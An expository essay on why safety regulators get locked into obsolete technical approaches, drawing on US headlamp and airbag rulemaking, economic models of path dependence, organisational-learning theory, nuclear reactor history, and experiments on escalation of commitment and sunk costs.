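# How safety agencies get locked into obsolete technical approaches

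## What lock-in means for a safety agency

Safety agencies sometimes stay with a technical approach after a better one has become available, which researchers call lock-in. Headlamps are a small example. Since 2006, European rules have allowed adaptive headlamps, which use a camera to find other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. In early 2022 no carmaker offered them in the United States. The American standard recognised only an upper and a lower beam, and carmakers were unsure whether a beam that was partly each was legal. Toyota petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to change the standard in 2013. The agency proposed a change in 2018 and finalised it in February 2022. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) describes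 this history.

A safety agency is a public body that regulates a technology, tests it, sets standards for it or funds research on its safety. Its technical paradigm is its people's shared view of what the safety problem is, which methods address it and what counts as proof of success. For American headlamps, the problem was a trade-off between seeing far and dazzling others, the method was to fit two beams and switch between them, and the proof was a laboratory measurement of light at fixed points. Lock-in means staying with such an approach mainly because of past commitment to it, when a better one is available.

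Organisation scholars use "lock-in" a little differently. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) define it as a loss of flexibility, which may do no harm for years and becomes harmful only when circumstances change. Two fixed headlamp beams, for example, were sensible while no lamp could do better. They also say that a locked-in organisation still has room for minor variation. US rules allowed devices that switch automatically between the upper and lower beam, versions of which carmakers had sold since the 1950s. These devices were an improvement, but they kept the two-beam design.

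### Lag, capture and reasonable waiting

Much slow regulation has causes other than lock-in. Regulatory lag is any delay in responding to a new technology, and an agency can lag even when it has no old approach to defend. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, lists causes of this kind: many technologies arriving at once, products that change while officials are still drafting rules, and several regulators with a claim on the same product. An agency in that position needs staff and time, and abandoning old commitments would not help it much.

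Capture means that an agency serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. It can look like lock-in from outside, since established firms often prefer the rules they have already paid to meet. Checking whether the firms wanted the change helps tell the two apart. Industry resistance is a poor explanation for NHTSA's delay over the new headlamps, because Toyota petitioned for them, and Volkswagen and BMW each asked for an exemption to sell them early. NHTSA left both exemption requests undecided until the day it published the final rule, and then denied them.

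Waiting can also be the right decision. Margan describes the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is young and easy to control, and by the time the effects are plain, society depends on it and it is hard to control. A regulator that acts early may therefore write the wrong approach into law. Waiting is easier to defend when the agency says what it is waiting for and actively seeks it. In 1976 the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended a requirement for automatic crash protection because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars to win acceptance first. His successor thought the trial unnecessary and cancelled it within months. Whichever of them was right, Coleman had a reason to wait beyond attachment to seatbelts.

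### A three-part test

A charge of lock-in needs three things to be true:

1. **Availability.** A better approach existed, and the agency could feasibly have adopted it.
2. **Knowledge.** The agency could have known this at the time, from evidence within its reach.
3. **Commitment.** The agency's earlier commitments delayed the change.

The first two conditions come from *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, in which the economists Liebowitz and Margolis use the example of the VHS videotape format's victory over Beta. If the formats were equally good, history decided the winner but nobody lost by it. If Beta later proved better in ways that no buyer could have foreseen, the choice was regrettable but not a mistake at the time. The market made an avoidable error only if people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better and had a workable way to get it adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis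 call this third-degree path dependence and think it rare, partly because losses give people a reason to look for a way out. Sydow and colleagues object that this reduces a real phenomenon to a negligible one. Whoever is right about markets, Liebowitz and Margolis's argument looks weaker for a regulator, because a firm that could profit by selling a better videotape cannot issue a better safety standard and win the agency's customers.

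Feasibility has to include the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm is better off keeping old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running the new. Suppose a laboratory's old test costs $100 a run, and a new one costs $80 a run plus $50 a run for the equipment. If both give equally good evidence, the laboratory should keep the old test until it wears out. A safety agency must also count the injuries that a better test would prevent, and people usually disagree about this part of the calculation.

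The headlamp case mostly meets the first two conditions. The lamps were on sale abroad, and by 2013 at the latest NHTSA had a petition describing how they worked and how they might improve safety. But NHTSA said in 2022 that it could not practicably quantify the benefits, so the case that the lamps were better rested on a judgement about visibility and glare. Commitment explains only part of the delay. The two-beam standard created the legal doubt, but NHTSA also had to develop a test, and nothing in its account shows that this work had to take nine years. Some of that time was probably ordinary lag.

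Knowledge is the hardest condition to judge, because the person judging already knows how things turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured this effect by asking people whether a city should pay for staff to tend a bridge through the winter in case of flood. Some decided beforehand, and others decided as jurors after an accident. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the people without hindsight wanted the precaution, compared with 56.9% of those who knew of the accident. The jurors also thought the flood had been more likely than the first group did.

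Anyone writing the history of an obsolete standard already knows the outcome, as those jurors did. The best protection is to rely on documents written before the outcome, such as petitions, test reports and dissenting memos, and to count the warnings that proved wrong as well as the one that proved right. Even this doesn't establish what would have happened if the agency had acted differently. Jeroen van der Heijden, a scholar of regulation, notes in *Regulatory failure* (2022) that claims of regulatory failure usually lack an objective benchmark. He observes that journalists and politicians ask "compared with what?" when a regulator claims success, but often forget to ask it when they allege failure.

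### Two kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule names the technology or method that firms must use. In 1967 the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all cars. A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets firms choose the method. The 1977 version of Standard 208 came closer to this. It required cars to protect front-seat occupants without the occupants having to do anything, and manufacturers could choose airbags or automatic belts. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) cites a Clinton-era executive order that directs US agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible.

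The labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" are too loose to support the claim that prescriptive rules cause lock-in and performance-based rules cure it. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies argue that officials put too much weight on both labels. They prefer to ask whether a rule fixes means or ends, and whether it deals with one contributor to a risk or with the risk as a whole. Many people call a rule "performance-based" when it requires a firm to run a safety management system, though such a rule fixes a means (the system) and demands no particular result.

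The old headlamp standard mixed performance and design requirements. It set minimum and maximum amounts of light in given directions, but it specified those amounts for two named beams. Performance requirements also need a test, so even a rule that leaves the choice of device open can lock everyone into one test method.

### How a US agency makes or withdraws a rule

Congress's research staff describe the usual procedure in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). It has four main steps:

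1. **Proposal.** The agency publishes a notice with the terms or subject of the rule and its legal authority. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it before publication.
2. **Public comment.** Anyone interested can respond, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must read the comments and may change its plan.
3. **Final rule.** The agency publishes the rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments, after another White House review if the rule is significant. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.
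4. **Court review.** People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required step.

An agency that wants to repeal a rule must generally go through the rulemaking process again. But before it publishes a final rule, it can usually withdraw the rule without asking for comment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains.

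After NHTSA dropped the automatic-protection requirement, the Supreme Court made explicit that an agency must explain a repeal. Justice White wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency rescinding a rule must give a "reasoned analysis" beyond what it might have to give if it had never acted. He described a presumption "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record." This makes it harder to repeal good rules on a whim, but also harder to repeal obsolete ones, which is why some reformers favour planned adaptation (a built-in duty to gather new evidence on a rule and revise it on a schedule) or sunset clauses (which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it).

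Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", which courts have mostly read as an emergency exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) write in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration has regularly invoked this exception to amend or repeal rules. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 did not go through notice and comment. Earlier administrations also used exceptions to notice and comment, so that figure alone does not show how much has changed. Court review may change too. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court whether federal judges may void a rule for everyone. For a government that can drop rules this fast, discarding sound rules is a bigger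 problem than lock-in.

### Four things that can lock in

The legal rule is the most visible part of lock-in, and the procedure described above is a major reason it stays in place. An agency's research budget, its staff's skills and its test methods can each stay the same for other reasons, and may do so even after the rule changes.

An agency faces fewer formal obstacles when it changes its research budget. The law on rulemaking exempts matters relating to grants and contracts from notice and comment, so an agency can often redirect research money without a public proceeding, though Congress can forbid it to spend money on a particular purpose. If an agency still funds the same approach for many years, as happened with vehicle-to-vehicle radio in the United States, the people and institutions involved probably explain this more than the procedure does.

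Skills are harder to see from outside because the text of a rule doesn't show whether anyone in the agency can apply it. An agency may adopt performance-based regulation, but its inspectors will probably apply it badly if nobody retrains them, as van der Heijden reports from earlier research. An inspector who has spent a career checking whether a part is present now has to judge whether a firm's argument for safety is sound.

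Test methods may have caused the most delay with headlamps. European approval relies on an engineer who drives the car on public roads and observes whether the lamps cause glare. US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, which matters because American manufacturers certify their own cars and need to know in advance what counts as a pass. NHTSA therefore ruled out the European method and could not simply carry over 16 years of European approvals. In 2016 the engineering society SAE published a track test that used light meters and drew partly on NHTSA's own research. Its 18 scenarios all followed a straight path and simulated bends through the placement of the equipment. NHTSA wanted real curves and proposed a more elaborate test in 2018, then ran further trials to simplify it after manufacturers objected to the cost.

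### The opposite error

Premature abandonment means dropping an approach that would have proved worth keeping. The 1981 repeal of the automatic crash protection requirement is a good candidate. According to White, NHTSA estimated in 1977 that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In July 1980 the agency reported that experience with thousands of cars on the road had confirmed the benefits, and it put the saving at 9,000 lives a year. The next year, under a new administration and with the car industry in difficulty, the agency dropped the requirement.

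NHTSA argued that the rule no longer justified its cost of about $1 billion. The agency still believed that the technology worked, but it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, and manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could detach most of those belts and leave them off. But the agency could have required airbags, or belts that owners could not detach. A federal appeals court faulted it for not considering the airbag option at all, and the Supreme Court agreed that it had not adequately explained the repeal.

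Airbags turned out to be worth having. Frontal airbags saved an estimated 2,790 lives in 2017, according to NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019). The early forecasts were much higher, but they also covered automatic belts and were made when few people buckled up. By 2017 seatbelts were saving an estimated 14,955 lives a year. The agency's own report of July 1980 is stronger evidence against the repeal because it doesn't rely on hindsight.

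### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce lock-in under stated assumptions, but not that the mechanism operated in a given agency. Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who gets which information, but the subjects are usually individuals making one decision, not agencies with budgets and statutes. Case histories, the most common method in research on organisational path dependence according to Sydow and colleagues, follow real decisions in order and can reveal who knew what and when. They have a selection problem, however, because writers tend to choose cases whose endings they already know. Comparisons across many agencies can show how common slow change is and what tends to accompany fast change, but agencies differ in so many ways that causes are hard to identify. Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing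 Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, found it unclear how scholars could support claims of path dependence with evidence at all. A claim of lock-in is better supported when a mechanism that works in a model or an experiment also appears in an agency's own dated records.

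## Economic and organisational models of lock-in

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) introduces it with the example of an island where people have just acquired cars and may drive on either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once slightly more drivers happen to keep left, everyone else has a strong reason to keep left too. No one could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences. Once the drivers have settled on a side, paying a few of them to switch would achieve nothing.

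### How early chance can settle a choice

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half the adopters lean towards A and half towards B. Arthur assumes that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience of using it leads to better versions. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

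Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates the model with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, people who lean towards A get 10 from it and 8 from B, and the others get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology then add 1 to its value for everyone. At first people follow their own preferences, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually one technology gets more than 20 adoptions ahead. The extra adoptions are then worth more than 2, so even people who lean the other way choose it, and its lead can only grow. With these numbers, each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes roughly 400 adoptions on average for one to win.

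The lead needed for lock-in is the contrary preference divided by the value each adoption adds (here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20). Weak preferences and fast learning therefore bring lock-in sooner. If returns fall with adoption, as they do for hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out, people turn to whichever technology is behind. The market then settles near an even split, whatever happened early on.

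Neither technology in this version is better for everybody. In a later version by Arthur, also reported by Puffert, the worse technology can win. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more at that point. Later adopters have at least as much reason to choose A, so B never gets the use that would improve it. If everyone had adopted B instead, adopters would have been better off than with A after about thirty adoptions.

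Arthur concludes that a government that clearly favours one technology should support it at the start. Once a technology is locked in, a small subsidy to its rival changes nothing, and a large one may simply drive out the locked-in technology. But he admits that a technology's eventual value may be hard to judge, and that exploring many unknown technologies is expensive.

He thinks that in the most common real case, which differs a little from all of these, people choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. This case is the closest to a safety agency's position. Laboratories buy the equipment for an official test, manufacturers design products to pass it, and each would lose by being the only one to move to a new test.

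### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis based their objection on the version in which B starts at 4. If adopters know the payoffs and expect enough others to follow, they will choose B from the start. If they don't know the payoffs, somebody who does can buy the rights to B, pay the first adopters to take it and charge later ones more. A hundred adopters would get 1,750 in total from B and 1,450 from A, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, but the payoffs add up to 1,750.) Avoidable lock-in to A would therefore occur only if everyone who knew B was better failed to profit from that knowledge.

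The most famous real example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, has not held up well. Arthur called it "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates the advantage at about 10%. Puffert accepts that switching to Dvorak would probably cost more than it gained.

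Defenders of the theory say it was never mainly about obvious mistakes. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already pointed out that Arthur's model applies when people have limited information. Paul David, who made the QWERTY case famous, had argued that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. These are good replies, but they don't support a charge against an agency, because such a charge fails if the agency could not have known better.

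Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger case of avoidable loss, and regulation helped to cause it. Puffert cites Scott's finding that replacing them with larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the rules obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Those rules had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when they stopped the railways from exploiting wagon owners. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Puffert is still not certain that the loss was avoidable in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because Scott did not ask whether changing the rules sooner would have been worth the cost.

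In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for claims of harmful lock-in, but they limit this conclusion to private markets. They say that less is known about other settings, which include safety agencies.

### Competency traps

Lock-in can also arise within an organisation, without a market. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived equipment. People take years to build a shared way of working, and they can't replace it piece by piece without confusing each other.

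Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a related problem they call a competency trap. People get good results from an inferior procedure, so they use it more and become better at it. They never use the superior procedure enough to do well with it, so every comparison favours the old one. Gains from practice can be large. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of each airframe fell as more were built.

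Levitt and March think people are unlikely to stay with the old procedure if the new one has much greater potential. They are also more likely to switch if they quickly get better at using the new one. But quickly learning which procedure seems best makes them more likely to get stuck, probably because they pick a favourite before giving the others a fair trial.

Superstitious learning occurs when people draw confident but mistaken lessons about what caused their results. If an organisation nearly always succeeds, its members credit whatever they were doing at the time. Safety agencies are probably prone to this because serious accidents are rare with many technologies. An inspector can use a weak method for years without seeing such an accident and conclude that the method works.

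### What happens when everyone agrees

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, getting better at what one already does, from exploration, trying things whose value is unknown. The rewards of exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to a different part of the organisation. March argues that organisations that learn from experience therefore tend to improve at exploitation and neglect exploration.

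March also simulated how an organisation comes to hold its beliefs. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, and with no belief about some of them. The organisation's official code of beliefs starts blank. In each period, people who disagree with the code adopt its view with some probability, which March calls the rate of socialisation. The code also moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. March varied the rate of socialisation and the rate at which the code changes, and repeated the simulation 80 times.

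Everyone eventually held the same beliefs, but those beliefs were not necessarily true. Organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly, and the results were best by far when the code also learned quickly from those members. The code could learn only from people who disagreed with it, and fast socialisation removed that disagreement before the code had learned much.

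March kept reality fixed in these runs, but his rules imply that if the world changed after everyone had agreed, no beliefs would change, because nobody would know more than the code. Bringing in new staff is one way to restart learning. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extended March's simulations and found that a low level of staff turnover improved learning and reduced the harm from fast socialisation. Experimentation also helped, as long as it wasn't excessive.

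An agency that trains every recruit thoroughly in its approved method may therefore end up knowing less than it otherwise would. The result is only suggestive, because the people in March's model never observe reality directly. Real inspectors see test results and accident reports, which should correct at least some of their shared errors.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Experts sometimes miss important changes in a technology. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) define an architectural innovation as one that links existing components in a new way. Knowledge of each part remains useful, but knowledge of how the parts fit together becomes obsolete. Henderson and Clark argue that established firms find this loss hard to recognise and correct because that knowledge is built into how the organisation is set up. Their example is makers of photolithographic alignment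 equipment, which semiconductor manufacturers use to line up the patterns on a chip.

The adaptive headlamp is arguably an example from safety regulation. Lamps and cameras were both familiar, but now a camera controlled the beam from moment to moment. A test of the lamp on its own therefore could not show whether it would dazzle an oncoming driver.

Henderson later used the same industry to compare two explanations of why established firms fail when technology changes. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, these are that newcomers have stronger incentives to invest and that established firms do less productive research. The difference matters for agencies too, because a legal deadline may prompt an agency that lacks incentives to act, but an agency whose staff don't understand the new technology may meet the deadline with a bad test.

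### How far ahead must a director look?

Suppose that an old method gives 10 units of safety a year. A new one gives 6 in its first year and improves by 3 with each year of use, to 9, then 12, then 15. A director who compares the two each January, looking only at the coming year, keeps the old method because 10 is more than 6. The new method doesn't improve while it goes unused, so the comparison is the same every January and the director never switches. Looking only one year ahead can cause this lock-in even without escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because one chose it or has already invested in it.

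The old method leads by 30 units to 27 over three years, but the new one leads by 42 to 40 over four. The switch is therefore worthwhile only to a director who looks at least four years ahead. A director who switches and leaves after three years will have a lower total than one who kept the old method, even though the new method produced 12 units in the third year. The successor gets the benefit, which is a reason to look closely at the fixed terms that some funders set for programme managers.

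Looking further ahead doesn't settle whether the agency should switch. It loses 4 units in the first year and 1 in the second before it gains anything. If the units are lives, the new method later saves different people from those who die in the first two years. The four-year advantage also disappears if the director discounts future benefits by about 14% a year.

The director also can't be sure that the new method will improve. Suppose it will either improve as described or stay at 6 forever, and that the director can find out which by using it for a year. Keeping the old method gives 40 units over four years. The table shows the probability of improvement at which each of three other plans would match that on average.

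| Plan | Total if the method improves | Total if it doesn't | Chance of improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch completely and stay | 42 | 24 | 89% |
| Switch completely, but go back after a year if there is no improvement | 42 | 36 | 67% |
| Try it on a tenth of the work for a year, then decide | 45.6 | 39.6 | 7% |

The small trial does well because it risks only 0.4 units and the old method still covers nine-tenths of the work while staff learn. But this assumes staff learn as much from a small trial as from full use. If they learn only whether the method has promise, and still start from 6 when the agency switches, the trial can't make up its losses within four years. Over five years, it would need a 20% chance of success to break even.

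A trial can also lead an agency to abandon a new method too early. An official who looks only at the first year's result sees 6 units against 10 and drops the new method, even though its rate of improvement matters more. Constant switching is no better. If a promising new method appeared every year and the agency always adopted it, the agency would get 6 units each year, or 24 over four years. March warns that organisations which only explore end up with many undeveloped ideas and little competence. The agency also needs to keep some people who can still use the old method, or it won't be able to go back to it.

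### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a good test of these ideas because safety is central to it and governments have been involved from the start. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

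In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990), Robin Cowan studied how light-water reactors became dominant. According to Puffert's summary, Cowan attributed this to temporary circumstances. Engineers had already developed light-water reactors for submarines, and during the Cold War, demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology quickly had more political value than finding the most efficient design. After that, engineers had so much experience with light water that it was the rational choice for each new reactor.

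The way learning increased an early lead fits Arthur's model well. The early lead itself fits less well, because it came from governments pushing the technology for their own reasons rather than from the random order in which buyers arrived.

The evidence that light water was the wrong choice is weaker. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* makes a stronger claim, that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But these claims can't be checked, because the alternatives never received equal development. Liebowitz and Margolis raise this objection to a similar claim about early electric cars, which they say no evidence can refute because it depends on what people would have learned from investments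 they never made.

Past commitment clearly mattered in the reactor case. It is less clear that a better approach was available, since power companies could not simply order a design that existed only on paper. Governments and the nuclear industry had made the main choices, so safety regulators were not solely responsible. Regulators may have added to the effect, though, because assessing each light-water reactor makes the next one easier to assess but does not help with a new design.

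Cowan later modelled a choice between technologies of unknown merit, in which each trial improves a technology and reduces uncertainty about it. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a central planner in this model considers what later users will learn from a trial, and so may avoid a lock-in that would occur if buyers chose separately. A safety agency that funds research resembles this planner more than any one power company does.

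### What models cannot establish about a real agency

Arthur wrote that it was still unproven whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy. They are hard to apply to an agency, first because nobody records units of safety and the agency can't know how fast a new method will improve until people have used it. In the director's example, the new method pulls ahead in the fourth year because it gains 3 units a year. If it gained 2, it would pull ahead in the sixth year, and if it gained 1, in the tenth. Someone judging the agency afterwards could therefore make almost any delay look foolish or excusable by choosing a different rate.

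The models also offer several explanations for the same behaviour. An agency that has kept the same test for twenty years may be waiting for manufacturers and laboratories to move together, in which case a common changeover date would help. Its staff may be much better at the old test, and need a trial and time to learn the new one. They may all have had the same training, so that nobody questions the test, or they may see a new product as a familiar one because they recognise all its parts. The old test may also still be the better one. The lack of change alone does not show which explanation applies, and a changeover date would do harm if the staff could not yet run the new test.

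## Experiments on why people keep funding a failing course

The models above can produce lock-in even if every official readily admits mistakes. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw suspected that many people are reluctant to admit them. His *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) began research on escalation of commitment. It reported an experiment in which people put more money into their own earlier choice when it was failing than when it was succeeding. Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result.

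### Staw's research-funding experiment

Staw recruited 240 undergraduates, who took part for course credit. Each played a senior manager of a company with falling earnings and an extra $10 million for research and development. All the money had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students chose the division themselves after reading ten years of sales and profit figures. The others read that another manager had already chosen.

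The students then saw figures for the next five years. A randomly chosen half learned that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and the rest learned the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if it was doing badly, but 46.0% (about $9.2 million) if it was doing well. Students who had inherited the choice showed less of this bias. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failure invest more to justify their original decision.

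This doesn't show that anyone decided badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students couldn't tell which division would earn more from new money, so they could have justified backing either. In 2009, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't involve saving face. Students who chose a division presumably thought it had better prospects, while many of those who inherited a choice would have preferred the other division all along. Similarly, an agency's staff may keep a method after bad results because they still believe in it. Better evidence might change their minds, whereas someone protecting a reputation would look for reasons to dismiss it.

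### Attempts to repeat it

Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case materials but changed the decision from research to advertising or product design. All 365 of their students made the first choice themselves, the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation. In five of seven comparisons, students gave less money to their original choice after bad results than after good ones. Across all seven, the average share they gave it was 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, also found no escalation when they repeated the part of Staw's experiment in which people responsible for the first choice receive bad news.

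Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers published a closer replication of Staw's experiment in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). They translated his materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, some of whom were responsible for the first choice. Responsibility accounted for almost none of the variation in what people allocated (a partial eta squared of 0.000, on a scale from 0 to 1), and responsible participants reacted to bad results no differently from the others. Participants gave a little more to whichever division was doing well (a partial eta squared of 0.016). The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.26 standard deviations.

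Białek and colleagues left out the short justification that Staw had the students responsible for the first choice write. Perhaps writing a justification commits people to their choice, which would matter for safety agencies because they often have to publish reasons for their rules. But Armstrong and colleagues asked their students to explain the first choice in writing and still found no escalation, so the missing step probably isn't the whole explanation.

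Other tests have given Staw more support. Martens and Orzen used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021). They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study with its plan set in advance, reported "partial support" for Staw.

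Sleesman and colleagues pooled the published research in a 2012 meta-analysis. Pooling cannot fully correct for unpublished experiments that found no effect, so the direct replications deserve more weight. Responsibility probably strengthens commitment in some circumstances, but researchers have not established which ones, so it is a weak basis for explaining why a particular agency kept a particular test.

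### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover. Unlike Staw's effect, the sunk-cost effect can occur even when the person deciding didn't make the original choice. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reported ten experiments on the sunk-cost effect, most of them questionnaires for students.

In the best-known experiment, by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a research project to build a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, and was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the funds anyway. Only 10 of 60 other students (17%) would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane when the company had spent nothing on it before. When the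 company was described as someone else's, the figures were 64% and 5%. Personal involvement seemed to have some effect here, but it made no difference in another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, and they drew no firm conclusion about it.

In another experiment, closer to an agency's problem, students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It was 50% faster than their own press and cost about half as much to run. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would have bought the competitor's press, but only 53% would have if the money had gone on a new press of its own. Some of those who refused wrote that they already had a good, expensive press. A laboratory that has recently equipped itself for an official test might turn down a cheaper and better test for the same reason.

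Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment with real money. They sold theatre season tickets to 60 people at randomly assigned prices of $15, $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half the difference disappeared. The experiment is fairly weak evidence that sunk costs affect real behaviour, though researchers often cite it as proof. Price had no significant effect over the season as a whole, and the first-half result depended on one-tailed tests of groups of fewer than 20 people.

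The size of the effect also varies between groups of students. In one question, students imagined they had tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. In the first experiment, 54% chose the more expensive trip, but in a later one only about a third did. Students who had studied economics did not answer significantly differently from those who hadn't, even when an economics professor handed out the question in class.

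Prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, offers one explanation. It assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size, and a fan has a ticket to a football game in a blizzard. Sitting in the cold feels like losing $16, which is 4 units of pain, and the game gives 4 units of pleasure. A fan who got the ticket free is indifferent between going and staying at home. One who paid $9 for it suffers 3 units of pain by staying at home. If that fan goes, the ticket and the cold count as a single loss of $25, or 5 units of pain, which the pleasure of the game reduces to 1. The fan who paid therefore goes. Arkes and Blumer think this leaves out the motive, which they believe is a wish not to appear wasteful.

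*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that findings on sunk money have been largely consistent, with some failures to replicate. The sunk-cost effect is therefore better supported than Staw's finding about responsibility.

### When persistence makes sense

Continuing a project after spending a lot of money on it can be the right choice. Suppose an agency has spent $90 million developing a test, needs another $10 million to finish it, and expects $20 million of benefits. It should finish, even though starting was an error, because it will gain $20 million for $10 million. If someone then offers an equally good test for $5 million, the agency should switch. The $90 million matters only because it reduced the cost of finishing to $10 million. "We have come too far to stop" can therefore be a good argument if it means that finishing will now cost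 little, but not if it refers to the money already spent.

Early losses may also be a poor guide to a project's eventual value. Arkes and Blumer borrow Brockner and colleagues' example of waiting for a bus. A long wait can be a reason to expect the bus soon, so it may be sensible to keep waiting. Northcraft and Wolf concluded that carrying on is not necessarily irrational in many experiments of this kind, where people bear small losses while they wait for a reward. Research often loses money before it makes any, and the new method in the earlier switching example took four years to pull ahead overall. But this argument needs some evidence that the reward is still likely to come, and an agency that repeats it every year whatever the results has stopped learning from them.

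Persistence can also benefit the person in charge without benefiting the organisation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who escalated after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. The pattern reversed when there was no prior investment. An official who expects such reactions may keep a programme going while knowing that it is failing, and teaching them about sunk costs would achieve little.

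### What helps people stop

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing people's commitment to a losing choice. Three worked: setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if results fell short, judging people by how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, and making a bad outcome less threatening to them. A target set in advance makes it harder to redefine success later. Judging the process lets people admit that a reasonable decision has failed.

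US agencies already face a version of this second remedy, judging officials by their process. Under *State Farm*, they must justify repealing a rule, but they usually don't have to explain leaving an old one in place. The remedy would do more to reduce lock-in if officials also had to justify keeping a method.

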